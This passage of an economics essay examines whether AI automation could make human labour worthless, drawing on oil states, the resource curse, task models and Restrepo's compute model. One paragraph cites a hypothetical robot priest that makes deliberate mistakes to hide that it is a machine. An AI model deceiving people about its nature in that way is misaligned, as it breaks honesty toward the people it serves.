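Later work disputes Caselli and Feyrer's result. They had no direct data on income from natural resources, so they estimated it from the value of land and minerals, assuming these yield the same return as machines. Monge-Naranjo, Sanchez and Santaeulalia-Llopis (2019), in *Natural Resources and Global Misallocation*, used data on actual resource rents and found that capital is substantially and persistently misallocated between countries. Lowe, Papageorgiou and Pérez Sebastián (2019), in *The public and private marginal product of capital*, object that private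 investors care about the return on private capital, whereas Caselli and Feyrer also counted roads, schools and other public capital. The size of the gap in returns is therefore unsettled, but all sides accept that natural resources make up a larger share of non-labour income in poor countries and that estimates that ignored this were wrong.

### Rich countries with little land

Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands are strong evidence against the view that a lack of natural resources causes low wages. The Netherlands has about as much arable land per person as Bangladesh, and Japan and South Korea have less. None of the three now gets most of its income from its own fuel or minerals, although the Netherlands long earned a lot from natural gas. Yet output per person in each is more than ten times that of Bangladesh. South Korea had the same farmland in 1990 as in 1960, so its natural resources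 cannot explain why wages rose so much in between. Better technology, more equipment, schooling and effective government are much more likely explanations.

The countries of the Americas and Australasia are the usual evidence that rich natural resources can attract capital and support high wages. Lewis pointed out that most of the capital exported in the century before he wrote went there rather than to India or China, because investors could open up unused land and mines. But a country can also do very well without rich resources by selling manufactured goods and buying food and fuel. Lewis named Japan and Great Britain among the countries that had to do this.

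A shortage of land in a rich country may raise the price of land instead of lowering wages. Caselli and Feyrer cite estimates for 1978 in which land made up 51% of all capital in Japan, compared with 12 to 27% in the other countries, most of them also rich. Japanese workers nevertheless received about the same share of national income as American workers, and their wages rose even though landowners held a great deal of wealth.

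The objection therefore shows that land per person doesn't decide a country's wages. It is less effective against the argument about AI, for two reasons. Japan and South Korea, like England, rely on land and energy in other countries, which the whole world can't do. Their wages also rose because capital and technology grew much faster than the number of workers, but such growth need not raise wages if machines can do the work.

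### Cheap workers and unnecessary workers

On the farms Lewis described, some people's marginal product is below the cost of keeping them alive, which is Korinek and Juelfs's weak form of redundancy. They survive because they have a claim on something else, usually a share of the family's harvest, and they lose that claim if they lose the land. People who owned nothing but their labour would be similarly unprotected if machines made that labour worthless.

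The factories are different because their owners can't make a larger profit without hiring more people. In the autumn of 2023, protests and strikes closed hundreds of garment factories in Bangladesh, and the government raised the minimum wage by 56%, though the unions had asked for a minimum nearly twice as high. Each striker was easy to replace, but the industry could not run without any workers. A labour surplus therefore explains why workers earn little, but not how an economy would treat workers it didn't need at all.

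Marx had argued that machinery would keep adding to the reserve of unemployed workers. Lewis rejected this because the growth of capital had so far reduced the reserve. But he had in mind machines that needed people to run them. Machines that run without workers could keep the reserve from ever running out. For this reason, Schlogl and Sumner (2020) expect a "robot reserve army" to hold down wages in developing countries, as they argue in *Disrupted Development and the Future of Inequality in the Age of Automation*.

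## Oil economies: large output with few local workers

Unlike a garment factory, an oil field needs very few workers once the wells and platforms are in place, so a government that owns oil can collect a large income that most of its citizens did nothing to produce. Oil economies come closer to income without labour than any others that exist, so they are the best place to see who gets such income and why.

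### Who does the work

Norway's petroleum industry directly employed about 69,000 people in 2025, according to *Employment in the petroleum industry* on the official site Norsk Petroleum. That is a little over 2% of the country's workers. With suppliers included, Statistics Norway's *Ripple effects of the petroleum industry* links 178,700 jobs to the industry. The Ministry of Energy's *Revised national budget 2026* (2026) puts the state's net income from petroleum in 2025 at 664 billion kroner, about $13,000 per resident.

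Kuwait's government collected 16.5 billion dinars ($54 billion) in the 2025–26 fiscal year, according to Xinhua's *Kuwait's actual budget deficit widens* (2026). Most of it came from oil, and the country has only about 1.5 million citizens. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog estimate that Equatorial Guinea, a small dictatorship in Central Africa, had a resource income of slightly more than $8,000 per person per year between 1995 and 2014. The table compares these three countries with the American state of Alaska. The years and poverty measures differ, so only the large gaps are meaningful.

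| | Resource income per person, per year | Workers in extraction | What people receive | Poverty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | about $13,000 | about 2% | public services and benefits | about 8% (below half the median income) |
| Kuwait | about $35,000 of state revenue per citizen, mostly from oil | 1 to 2% | public jobs, subsidies, no income tax | no official rate |
| Equatorial Guinea | about $8,000 (1995–2014) | a small share, partly foreign | very little | 77% (national line, 2006) |
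| Alaska | about $5,000 from the state's oil fund, plus current oil taxes | 3 to 4% | public services, a yearly dividend, no state income tax | about 10% (US line) |

Oil has not made labour worthless in any of these places. The Norwegian government expects unemployment of 2.1% in 2027 and wages that rise faster than prices. Oil income there comes on top of wages, because an oil well can't replace a nurse or a carpenter, as a robot might. Kuwait is closer to the case that worries people, because about four-fifths of its working citizens have government jobs, and for many of them the salary is partly payment for work and partly a share of the oil income.

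Kuwait still needs workers outside the oil industry. Migrants make up more than two-thirds of the population and most of the private workforce, and they build the houses, drive the taxis and look after the children. Their pay depends mainly on what they could earn in India, Egypt or Bangladesh, so the Gulf draws on the same surplus of labour that Lewis described. A Kuwaiti and a Bangladeshi in the same city can have very different incomes because only one is a citizen. We can therefore learn little from Kuwait about production without labour, but a good deal about how a country divides income when citizenship counts for more than work.

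Oil states also import most of their goods from countries where people make them. Kuwait imports nearly all its food, cars and machinery. Even in Norway, which has a large supply industry of its own, imports account for 42.5% of the petroleum industry's investment, according to Statistics Norway. The whole world couldn't live by selling oil, because there would be no other countries to buy it and make the goods.

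### The resource curse

The resource curse is the claim that countries rich in oil or minerals tend to do worse in the long run than countries without them. Richard Auty introduced the term in 1993, and the economist Paul Krugman calls the idea "familiar though controversial". The political version concerns how oil income affects a government.

Suppose a government spends $1 billion on schools, and national wages later rise by $4 billion a year. With a 30% tax on wages, it collects an extra $1.2 billion a year and soon recovers the cost. An oil-funded government with no income tax gets nothing back, because its revenue depends on the oil price and a few thousand technicians, some of whom can come from abroad. Taxpayers can also demand a say in return for their money, so rulers who can pay the army from oil revenue have less reason to answer to the public.

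Some theorists expect such rulers to buy loyalty with generous welfare, and others expect them to keep the money and neglect everyone else. Eibl and Hertog found examples of both. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource incomes per person, and each had one ruler for decades. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea they fell from 263 to 109, and most people stayed very poor. Eibl and Hertog's explanation is that autocrats share oil income when they face a credible threat of revolt, as Oman's sultan did in the 1970s.

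Ross (2015), in *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?*, reviewed the hundreds of studies published since 2001 and concluded that petroleum makes authoritarian governments last longer, increases some kinds of corruption and helps start violent conflicts in poorer countries.

Comparisons between countries can mislead, however, because oil states differ from other countries in many ways. Saudi Arabia might have been an absolute monarchy even without oil. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, therefore used data from 1800 onwards to test whether each country became less democratic as its resource income grew. A country's geography and early history stay the same, so they can't explain a change in how democratic it is. The study found no general tendency for oil or minerals to hold back democracy.

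Andersen and Ross reanalysed the same data and did find an effect, but only after the 1970s. Before that, foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil. Then governments nationalised the fields as prices soared, and the money went to rulers. This fits the proposed mechanism, which requires the government itself to have the income, though splitting the period leaves fewer cases to test it. Missing figures also distort the results, because dictatorships often publish no statistics and many studies leave out countries without them.

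Bad government may also cause dependence on oil, because war and misrule can ruin a country's other industries, leaving only oil to sell. NYU DRI's *An oil purse is a curse, of course?* (2010) summarises work by Christa Brunnschweiler and Erwin Bulte, who distinguished between having resources and depending on them. They found that countries with more resources grew faster and had better institutions.

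Established democracies seem to cope well with oil wealth. Norway, Canada and Denmark show no sign of the curse, and *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* cites Thad Dunning's finding that the oil-rich countries of Latin America have on average been more democratic than their neighbours. Venezuela is an exception, since an elected government there dismantled a democracy that had lasted four decades. The evidence therefore supports the claim that oil money helps dictators stay in power, but seldom turns a working democracy into a dictatorship.

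### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, apply this mechanism to AI. They argue that governments build schools partly because educated people pay more tax, and that technology companies offer free meals and laundry because engineers are scarce. Once AI can do the work, companies would earn their money from AI systems and governments would earn theirs by taxing those companies, so neither would gain by investing in people. They suggest watching where governments get their revenue. Corporate taxes made up 11.5% of it in the average rich country in 2022, whereas oil provides about 30% in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia.

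They expect this curse to be stronger than the one from oil. Oil runs out, which gives even a selfish ruler a reason to develop other industries, and oil states still need people to staff their ministries and armies. AI could take over those jobs. They doubt that the threat of revolt would work as it did in Oman, because a government with AI surveillance and armed drones would have less to fear. They think a country could avoid the curse if its institutions were strong enough to keep the income in public hands, or if people's work still mattered to its economy.

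One of Drago and Laine's main examples, the Democratic Republic of Congo, doesn't fit their argument. They point out that the country has $24 trillion worth of untapped minerals and that almost three-quarters of its people live on less than $2.15 a day. But minerals earn nothing until someone builds a mine, a road and a power line, and much of the price then goes to cover those costs. The Congolese government collects roughly $100 a year per inhabitant from all sources, and by Drago and Laine's figure about a third of that comes from mining. That is some $30 a head, far too little to support a population that doesn't work. The mining also depends on labour, since hundreds of thousands of Congolese dig for minerals by hand. In the passage that The Intelligence Curse quotes, the World Bank blames the poverty on conflict, political upheaval and authoritarian rule, which is closer to the view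 that misrule comes first. Equatorial Guinea supports their argument much better.

Norway is a harder case for Drago and Laine, who call it an exception because it was already a stable democracy with an honest civil service when it found oil. The evidence on Canada, Denmark and Latin America suggests that it is less exceptional than they think. But neither Norway nor any other democracy has yet faced the situation they fear, in which citizens' work is worth nothing. In the Norwegian government's *Fiscal policy in 2026*, oil money covers 26.8% of planned spending, and most of the rest comes from taxes on workers and the companies that employ them.

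The comparison with oil has another weakness. Oil is profitable because nobody can make more of it, but Drago and Laine themselves stress that AI can't run out. Competitors can supply more AI, so AI companies could earn money as oil states do only if something kept AI scarce, such as a shortage of chips or energy, or one company's long lead over the others.

Readers on the online forum LessWrong raised different doubts when *The Intelligence Curse* appeared there. One objected that AI able to run the whole economy would already be dangerous and probably beyond human control, which made the loss of jobs a minor worry. This objection is about priorities, and if people do keep control of AI, the question of who gets the income remains. *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse* largely accepts the warning in *The Intelligence Curse* and proposes citizens' assemblies of ordinary people drawn by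 lot.

### How Norway and Alaska share the income

The Norwegian state collects most of the profit from the country's oil through heavy taxes on oil companies and direct stakes in the fields. Norsk Petroleum's *The government's revenues* (2025) explains that it does so because petroleum earns extraordinary returns and belongs to society as a whole. The money goes into a fund that invests only abroad. Each year the government may spend about 3% of the fund's value, which is its expected return after inflation (IMF 2025), so in principle the fund can last forever.

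Spending under this rule depends on the size of the fund, not the price of oil. When the war with Iran pushed up energy prices in 2026, Norway's government raised its forecast of the year's oil and gas revenue from 557 billion to 721 billion kroner and wanted the extra money to go into the fund (Thorsson, 2026, *Norway raises oil, gas revenue forecast to $78 billion for 2026*).

Norway's oil fund held 22,014 billion kroner on 30 September 2026, about $430,000 per resident, after losing 670 billion in three months, according to NRK's *Negativ avkastning for oljefondet i tredje kvartal* (2026). For 2027 the government proposed to spend 608.4 billion, or 2.7% of the fund, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Vil bruke 608,4 mrd. oljekroner neste år* (2026). A budget deal in November added 7.4 billion. Split equally, this would give each resident about $12,000 a year, less than a fifth of an average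 full-time wage, so even the largest fund of its kind could not replace Norwegians' wages. But the fund has used oil money to buy shares in companies around the world, so if automation moved income from workers to shareholders, Norwegians would receive some of it.

Alaskans get part of their oil income in cash. The state constitution puts at least a quarter of oil and mineral royalties into the principal of the Permanent Fund. The legislature can spend the fund's earnings but not its principal. The fund reached $91.9 billion in 2026, and the state took $3.8 billion from it, about two-thirds of the revenue legislators can spend freely, according to Alaska News' *Permanent Fund sends $3.8 billion to the state* (2026). *Alaska to Pay Nearly 600,000 Residents $1,000 PFD Plus $200 Energy Relief* (2026) reported that nearly 600,000 people were due a $1,000 dividend that October, plus $200 towards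 energy costs. The first dividend, in 1982, was also $1,000, but prices have more than tripled since then.

The dividend has shrunk in real terms because it competes with everything else in the budget. A formula based on the fund's earnings used to set it, but since 2016 politicians have chosen the amount each year. The $1,000 payments cost about a sixth of what the state took from the fund. Keithley (2026), in *Why the Permanent Fund Dividend is an important part of Alaska's response*, objects that cutting the dividend to pay for government hurts middle- and lower-income families most. He campaigns for larger dividends, but the arithmetic supports him. A family of four that loses $4,000 gives up a tenth of its income if it earns $40,000, but only a hundredth if it earns $400,000. The legislature has also saved less, and for two years running it has moved none of the fund's earnings into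 the principal to make up for inflation (Alaska News, *The Permanent Fund earned $8.2 billion*, 2026).

Kuwait has saved too, in a Future Generations Fund that the government was not allowed to draw on. In 2025–26 the government spent 7.1 billion dinars more than it collected, a gap equal to nearly a third of its budget. In September 2026 the emir decreed that the treasury could draw on the fund within strict limits, according to MEED's *Kuwait ends ban on borrowing from wealth fund* (2026). The emir had suspended parliament in 2024, so no elected body voted on the change.

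## An economy automated task by task: whether people stay necessary

Oil states can live on income that few of their citizens work for because people in other countries make most of what they buy. If machines made those goods, wages everywhere would depend on whether some essential work still needed people. Economists study this with task models, which treat production as a list of tasks that either people or machines can do. These models are the main case against the first two steps of the argument, because a few remaining human tasks could keep labour scarce.

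### Why the last tasks matter most

In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones treat AI as the latest stage of automation that began at least 200 years ago. In their model every task is essential, and tasks are gross complements, so a surplus of one can't make up for a shortage of another. People can do any task, but machines can do only the automated ones. Firms spread the machines evenly over the automated tasks and the workers evenly over the others.

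Suppose there are 100 tasks and 100 workers. If machines do 50 of the tasks, two workers are available for each of the other 50. If machines then take over half of those, four workers are available for each of the remaining 25. Every halving doubles the labour available for each task that still needs people, even though the workforce has not grown. Those tasks were holding back output, so output can rise a great deal.

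If β is the share of automated tasks, K the number of machines and L the number of workers, each automated task gets K/β machines and each of the others gets L/(1 − β) workers. With an elasticity of one half between tasks, output is

Y = 1 / (β²/K + (1 − β)²/L).

The table applies this formula to 100 workers whose wage equals their marginal product.

| Tasks automated | Machines | Machines per automated task | Workers per remaining task | Output | Wage | Labour share |
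|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 100 | 0 | none | 1 | 100 | 1.00 | 100% |
| 50 | 400 | 8 | 2 | 320 | 2.56 | 80% |
| 75 | 400 | 5.3 | 4 | 492 | 1.51 | 31% |
| 80 | 400 | 5 | 5 | 500 | 1.00 | 20% |
| 75 | 1,600 | 21.3 | 4 | 1,024 | 6.55 | 64% |

With half the tasks automated, workers earn 80% of all income although machines outnumber them four to one. The machines' output is plentiful and therefore cheap, so most spending goes on what people still do. The economist William Baumol described this effect, now known as the cost disease, in 1967. Farming and manufacturing improved quickly and shrank as a share of the economy, while the share of services that were hard to improve grew. The tasks left to people also limit output. With 50 tasks automated, no number of machines could raise it above 400, and with 75 the limit is 1,600.

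Aghion and his co-authors simulated an economy that automates a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year. Output grows steadily, and the capital share rises from zero to about one-third, where it stays. Workers still earn the other two-thirds of income, even though the share of tasks they do shrinks towards zero. This outcome requires that automation not outpace investment by too much, or the capital share approaches 100%. It also requires that automation be the only kind of progress, because better machines for tasks already automated would lower the capital share further. Aghion and his co-authors acknowledge that nobody knows enough about how automation happens to say whether the forces raising the capital share or those lowering it will be stronger.

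### How tight the bottleneck is

Charles Jones points out that a desktop computer today has roughly 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but its user is not 100 million times more productive. Computers can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) quotes Jones's comparison alongside his example of a weak link, the single failed seal that destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones concludes that growth will speed up only after machines have taken over the vast majority of such links.

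Jones and Tonetti (2026) calculate in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* how much automation could raise output. If machines did half of all paid work in unlimited quantities, and that half accounts for a third of national income, output would rise by less than a fifth with an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.3. It would rise by half with an elasticity of 0.5, and more than triple with 0.75. Unlimited automation of 95% of the economy would multiply output by about 3.6 with an elasticity of 0.3 and by 20 with 0.5. Jones and Tonetti prefer 0.3, and cite an estimate of 0.4 to 0.5 for capital and labour as a whole.

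Jones and Tonetti also estimate how much past growth came from automation. If American firms had automated no further tasks after 1950, but their existing machines had improved as fast as they did, at least 87% of productivity growth up to 2023 would have disappeared. This figure depends on how quickly firms automated. Nobody recorded that, so Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to estimate it, which they call their "heroic measurement". If the true rate was half of ChatGPT's estimate, their minimum estimate of how much faster machines improve than people falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. The historical evidence for weak links is therefore suggestive, but it depends heavily on one uncertain input.

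Their simulations differ in what happens to the last few tasks. If machines eventually take them all, the capital share reaches 100% and growth explodes. If a small share of tasks always needs people, growth eventually slows to the rate at which people get better at them, which Jones and Tonetti put at 0.5% a year. Workers then receive almost all the income, because what machines make has become nearly free. In the simulations where automation continues at its historical pace, the two futures look the same for about 75 years, and income per person in 2060 is only 13% above its present trend. We therefore can't infer from steady growth today whether people will stay necessary. In the simulations where all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry, growth passes 6% a year by 2030 and explodes around 2060.

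Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes most of the disagreement about AI and growth to how seriously each side takes these bottlenecks. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, against 13% in Jones and Tonetti's fastest case, mainly on the grounds that automation will come sooner than they assume. Davidson and colleagues reached a similar result with a formal model, summarised in *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough.

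Recent evidence supports the critics on speed, at least for digital work. Jones and Tonetti estimate that the share of tasks left to people fell from 28% in 2000 to 19% in 2023, so firms automated less than 2% of the remaining tasks each year. The best score on the Remote Labor Index, by contrast, had risen about sixfold by July 2026. But the index measures what AI can do on a set of test projects, whereas Jones and Tonetti estimate what firms have automated, and firms can take years to reorganise.

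### When automation outruns investment

Wages can collapse even if people remain essential. In the table, automating 25 more tasks without building any more machines raises output by 54% and cuts the wage by 41%. The same machines have to cover more tasks, while the workers crowd into fewer. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, find that labour stays scarce only as long as each automated task has more capital than each remaining task has labour. In the example, labour stops being scarce when 80 tasks are automated, because every task then has either five machines or five workers.

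Beyond that point there are more workers than the human tasks can use, so some do the same work as machines and earn what a machine earns. The wage is back to 1.00, its level before automation, although output is five times as high and 20 tasks still need people. Making tasks harder to substitute for one another makes the fall steeper but does not move the threshold, which depends only on the amounts of capital and labour. In one of Korinek and Suh's examples, with ten units of capital per worker and an elasticity of substitution of 0.2, wages rise until machines do about 80% of tasks, then drop by about 85% before machines reach 91%.

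More capital can prevent this. In the last row of the table, the wage is 6.55 with four times as many machines and the same 75 tasks automated. Wages therefore depend on how fast investment grows relative to automation, and Korinek and Suh simulated four scenarios. Two use the range given by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who in May 2023 expected AGI within 5 to 20 years. The dates below are counted from the paper's publication in March 2024.

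| Scenario | What machines take over | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks each year, never all | They rise with output, by about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | Every task by 2044 | They rise a little, then collapse before full automation |
| Aggressive AGI | Every task by 2029 | They collapse around 2027 |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks within a few years, but a long tail remains | They collapse, then recover from about 2033 |

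The aggressive scenario now looks too fast, because it puts the wage collapse only months away and robots are still too expensive for almost all job tasks. The scenario with a bout of automation is more plausible, since AI has advanced much faster in office work than in physical work. Wages recover in that scenario because investment catches up and some tasks still need people, but the recovery takes years, and workers would need another income in the meantime.

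In Korinek and Suh's calibration, the wage starts at about 1.4 units. If it collapses to the 0.5 units a machine earns, workers lose nearly two-thirds of their pay. The wage then stays at 0.5 while output grows by 18% a year, because automation is the only kind of progress in the basic model. When they also let AI speed up research, wages start to rise again.

In their model, faster automation also raises wage growth only up to a point. If machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year, wages grow by 2% a year in the long run. At 9% they grow by 18%, the fastest possible rate. At 12% wage growth falls back to 12%, and above 18% wages collapse. The exact numbers depend on an assumed return to capital far higher than today's, but they show why workers might gain from fast automation and lose from still faster automation. A government that wanted the highest possible wage growth would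 let automation follow the baseline scenario until about year 14 and then slow it down. This would reduce output only a little at first, but eventually the economy would lose almost all of its potential output.

Averages also hide differences between workers. If people differ in the hardest task they can do, machines overtake the less skilled first. A shrinking group at the top could then earn more and more, while everyone else earns only what it costs to have a machine do the same work.

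Korinek and Suh then add an input that investment can't increase, such as land, minerals or sunlight, and give it 10% of income. Wages now collapse even under business as usual, where there is always something that only people can do. They peak after about 10 years, and labour stops being scarce after 25. Because more machines have to share the same minerals, each new machine adds less output than the one before, and investors eventually stop increasing the number of machines. But automation continues, so workers crowd into fewer and fewer tasks until there are more of them than those tasks can use. This result is the strongest support task models give to the argument, because wages collapse without full automation. But this version of the model leaves out technological progress, which could raise wages again, and Korinek and Suh did not build one that includes both progress and a fixed input.

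### Rising wages and a vanishing labour share

Every worker's real wage can also grow without limit while labour's share of income falls to zero, as Ray and Mookherjee (2021) show in *Growth, automation, and the long-run share of labor*. They start from the fact that an investor can own any number of machines but no more than one person's labour. As savings accumulate, machines become cheaper relative to wages, and firms automate more tasks without needing new inventions.

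The labour share falls to zero under four further conditions:

- Machines can do every task at some price, even if nobody finds it worthwhile yet.
- Some households are patient enough to keep saving.
- As people get richer, they go on dividing their spending between goods in the same proportions.
- Robots can build robots at a limited cost without human help.

Ray and Mookherjee illustrate the condition about robots with an example in which making one robot takes half a unit of labour, even when other machinery is free. If a robot can do only 0.4 of a worker's job, replacing that half unit takes 1.25 robots, so robots can never replace the people who make them, and labour keeps half of all income forever. If a robot can do 0.8 of the job, replacing it takes only 0.63 of a robot, and labour's share of income falls towards zero as long as saving keeps the economy growing.

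In that example the wage also has a ceiling, because robots replace people at the same fixed rate everywhere. Wages grow without limit only if people keep a large enough advantage in some occupation, however far automation goes, and can afford the training to move there. Suppose that output then grows by 5% a year and wages by 2%, with a constant workforce. After 50 years the average worker earns 2.7 times as much, but output is 11.5 times as high, so a labour share of 60% has fallen to 14%. A tiny labour share is therefore not evidence that wages no longer support people, although people debating AI often assume it is.

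The labour share could also hold up if new kinds of work appeared as fast as machines took over old ones. Korinek and Juelfs cite a finding that 63.5% of American workers in 2018 had job titles that did not exist in 1940. In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), the labour share settles at about 40% if no new tasks appear and about 60% if enough of them do. But the simulation assumes that new tasks go to people. Korinek and Suh argue that new jobs mostly recombine old abilities. Writing prompts for AI was a new job, but it involved describing a goal, reading the result and judging it. A machine that already had those abilities could do such a job as soon as it appeared.

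### Work that people want other people to do

Some work might stay with people because customers or voters prefer it that way. Korinek and Juelfs call these nostalgic jobs, such as those of priests, judges and lawmakers. Enough nostalgic jobs would keep labour scarce and wages growing even if machines could do everything. But customers would have to be able to tell a person from a machine, still want the person when the machine is at least as good, and have enough income to pay for the service.

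Sport passes the test of telling the difference, since spectators want to watch people compete even if robots are faster, but it employs few people. Religion is less secure. Korinek and Juelfs imagine a robot priest that understands people better than any human priest does and might make small mistakes on purpose to hide that it was a robot. A law requiring machines to identify themselves would help, but it would become harder to enforce as robots improved.

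It is doubtful that people would keep choosing a human who does the work worse when mistakes cause serious harm. Korinek and Juelfs think it might come to seem brutish to insist on human drivers if automated cars killed far fewer people, or on human judges if machines were less biased. It is less clear whether people would keep preferring humans for care. Jones and Tonetti expect people to go on comforting patients with dementia and running kindergarten classes for at least several decades, but partly because these jobs will be hard for machines to do. If machines became good at this work and patients came to trust them, the preference for humans could fade.

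Overseeing AI is at first an ordinary bottleneck, of the kind *Some Simple Economics of AGI* describes, because people catch some errors that machines miss. Once machines check better than people, human oversight becomes optional. People may still keep it indefinitely in order to stay in control, but that may not take many overseers, and a small group of them would raise everyone else's wages no more than the worker who presses the switch would.

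The income condition depends partly on the share of output that buyers spend on human services. Suppose that 100 workers earn 60 of a total output of 100, or 0.6 each, and that machines then raise output tenfold. If buyers spend 5% of the new total on human services, the workers share 50 and earn 0.5 each. If buyers spend 10%, the workers earn 1 each, although their share of income has fallen from 60% to 10%. A modest taste for human work is therefore enough to keep wages up in a rich economy. But how much buyers spend on human work depends on who has the money. If a few owners received nearly all of it, everyone else's wages would depend on how much personal service those few wanted to buy.

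## An economy in which computers can do all work: why wages need not fall

Korinek and Suh found that wages could collapse even while some tasks still needed people. Pascual Restrepo, an economist at Yale, is less gloomy about an economy in which no task needs workers. *We Won’t be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) concludes that wages would stop growing with output, but that workers as a group would earn at least as much as before AI, provided that labour and computing power are the only scarce inputs. Restrepo discloses that he has sat on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council since May 2025. Anyone can check his proofs, so his assumptions need more scrutiny.

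### What Restrepo assumes

Restrepo defines AGI as the knowledge of how to turn compute into any kind of work. For every task, some finite amount of compute, α, matches the output of one person. If L people and Q units of compute work on a task, the amount they get done is

X = L + Q/α.

When α is 10, ten units of compute can replace one worker. Before AGI, α is infinite for some tasks, meaning no amount of compute can replace workers in them. Restrepo also assumes that total compute grows without limit.

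To cover physical work, he lets Q stand for a bundle of compute and energy, with computers operating the machines. Unlimited growth is then a much stronger assumption, because the energy supply would also have to grow without limit. For work that seems to need a human touch, he argues that enough compute could make up for the lack of one, as with an AI therapist that knows the patient perfectly, never tires and is always available. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) object in *Discussion*, their comment on the paper, that compute could hardly replace athletes, because human struggle is part of what makes sport worth watching. They add that such exceptions matter little to the model, since output can grow without limit as long as computers can do enough of the other tasks.

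The last assumption is constant returns to scale, which means that doubling the workers and the compute doubles output. The assumption would be false if production also needed land or minerals that nobody could double.

### Which tasks computers take over

Bottlenecks are tasks that must expand or become ever more valuable if output is to grow without limit. Restrepo's examples are producing food and energy, maintaining infrastructure and doing science. All other tasks are supplementary, and these might include crafts, hospitality, customer support and the work of academic economists.

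The word "bottleneck" can be confusing, because most people who write about AI use it for a step that machines can't do yet. Seth Benzell and Fradkin report in their podcast episode *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?* that economists at the conference where Restrepo presented the paper urged him to choose another term. Benzell defends the term and equates bottlenecks with gross complements, but Restrepo's definition is wider. Suppose haircuts and everything else have an elasticity of substitution of 2, which makes them gross substitutes. If the number of haircuts stays the same while the rest of the economy grows without limit, the value of one more haircut also grows without limit, so haircuts are a bottleneck. A task is supplementary only if people eventually have little use for more of it, however rich they become.

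Computers end up doing at least some of every bottleneck task. If only people did one of these tasks, the amount of it couldn't grow, because the number of people is fixed, and its marginal product would rise with output. At some point a unit of compute would add more there than anywhere else, so a firm would gain by moving compute to it. People can go on doing the task alongside the computers.

### From a product to a sum

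In a simple example, an economy has two workers who make only bread and wine. Output is the square root of the product of the amounts of bread and wine, and a worker can make one unit of either in a day. Without computers, one worker bakes and the other makes wine, so daily output is 1 and each earns 0.5.

Computers then learn to bake, and ten units of compute do the work of one baker. Both workers move to wine, and output is

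Y = √(Q/10 × 2).

Compute and labour multiply each other here. More compute means more bread, which makes wine scarcer and the winemakers more valuable.

Next, computers learn to make wine, also at ten units per worker. A worker is now worth ten units of compute in either task, so the two of them add 20 units to the total. Firms split the total evenly between bread and wine, and output becomes

Y = 0.05 × (Q + 20).

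| What computers can do | Units of compute | Output | Wage of each worker | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 100% |
| Bread | 80 | 4 | 1 | 50% |
| Bread | 980 | 14 | 3.5 | 50% |
| Bread and wine | 80 | 5 | 0.5 | 20% |
| Bread and wine | 980 | 50 | 0.5 | 2% |

Once computers can do both tasks, extra compute makes more bread and wine but leaves the value of a worker unchanged. Each worker earns what ten units of compute would add, which is 10 × 0.05 = 0.5. In Restrepo's general formula, the wage is the value of one unit of compute multiplied by the number of units needed to replace the worker in the task where replacement takes the most compute.

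In this economy, a wage set by machines does not fall as the machines get cheaper, though people often expect it to fall until a worker earns no more than the price of the electricity a robot uses. If better software halved the compute needed for both tasks, a worker would replace only five units, but each unit would produce twice as much, so the wage would still be 0.5. Trammell similarly argues that if a kilowatt-hour can run a robot that does a day's valuable work, power companies will charge a high price for it, and the worker loses nothing as a result.

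Workers in supplementary jobs that computers don't do also gain nothing from growth. If matching a pianist takes ten units of compute that would produce 0.5 elsewhere, a concert hall that had to pay pianists 0.7 would use computers instead. Pianists therefore keep all the work only if they earn less than 0.5. People may value some arts and sports because humans perform them, but Restrepo expects these to bring growing incomes to only a few stars.

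Restrepo's figures suggest how quickly the labour share might fall. He cites estimates that a human brain performs 10^16 to 10^18 operations per second and that the world's computers could perform about 10^21, equivalent to 1,000 to 100,000 brains. If compute doubled every year, it would match eight billion brains after 16 to 23 years, and the labour share in his formula would then be one half. About seven years later it would be 1%. These dates depend on the comparison with brains, and software may need far more or far less compute than a brain to do the same job. Because nearly all income would go to the owners of compute, Restrepo suggests a universal income or treating compute as a public resource.

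If computers also do research in Restrepo's model, they raise the productivity of everything in the economy, including workers. Suppose compute grows by 30% a year and knowledge grows half as fast because ideas get harder to find. Output then grows by about 45% a year in the long run. The formula implies that wages grow by 15% a year, because each unit of compute that a worker saves becomes more valuable, but the labour share still falls towards zero.

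### Does comparative advantage protect wages?

Noah Smith's argument that people would keep well-paid jobs also depends on the value of computers' time. In his Noahpinion essay he claims that the argument holds however abundant compute becomes. A richer society finds ever more valuable uses for AI, so the value lost by diverting it to ordinary work keeps rising, and customers who have become very rich will happily pay $300 for a haircut. Restrepo's model supports only part of this. In the bread-and-wine economy, one more unit of compute adds 0.05 whether there are 80 units or 980, so the value lost by diverting it never falls to zero, but it doesn't rise either. It would rise only if new technology kept making compute more productive.

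Comparative advantage does not require people and computers to do different things. Suppose that matching a winemaker takes 40 units of compute and matching a baker still takes 10. A person saves the most compute by making wine, so both workers make wine. If computers only baked, 980 units of compute would give 98 units of bread, the workers would add 2 of wine, and output would be 14. If computers made wine too, the economy would have 53 units of bread and about 13 of wine, and output would be 26.5. Restrepo makes this point in his slides, also with bread and wine, and asks what good a lot of bread would be without wine.

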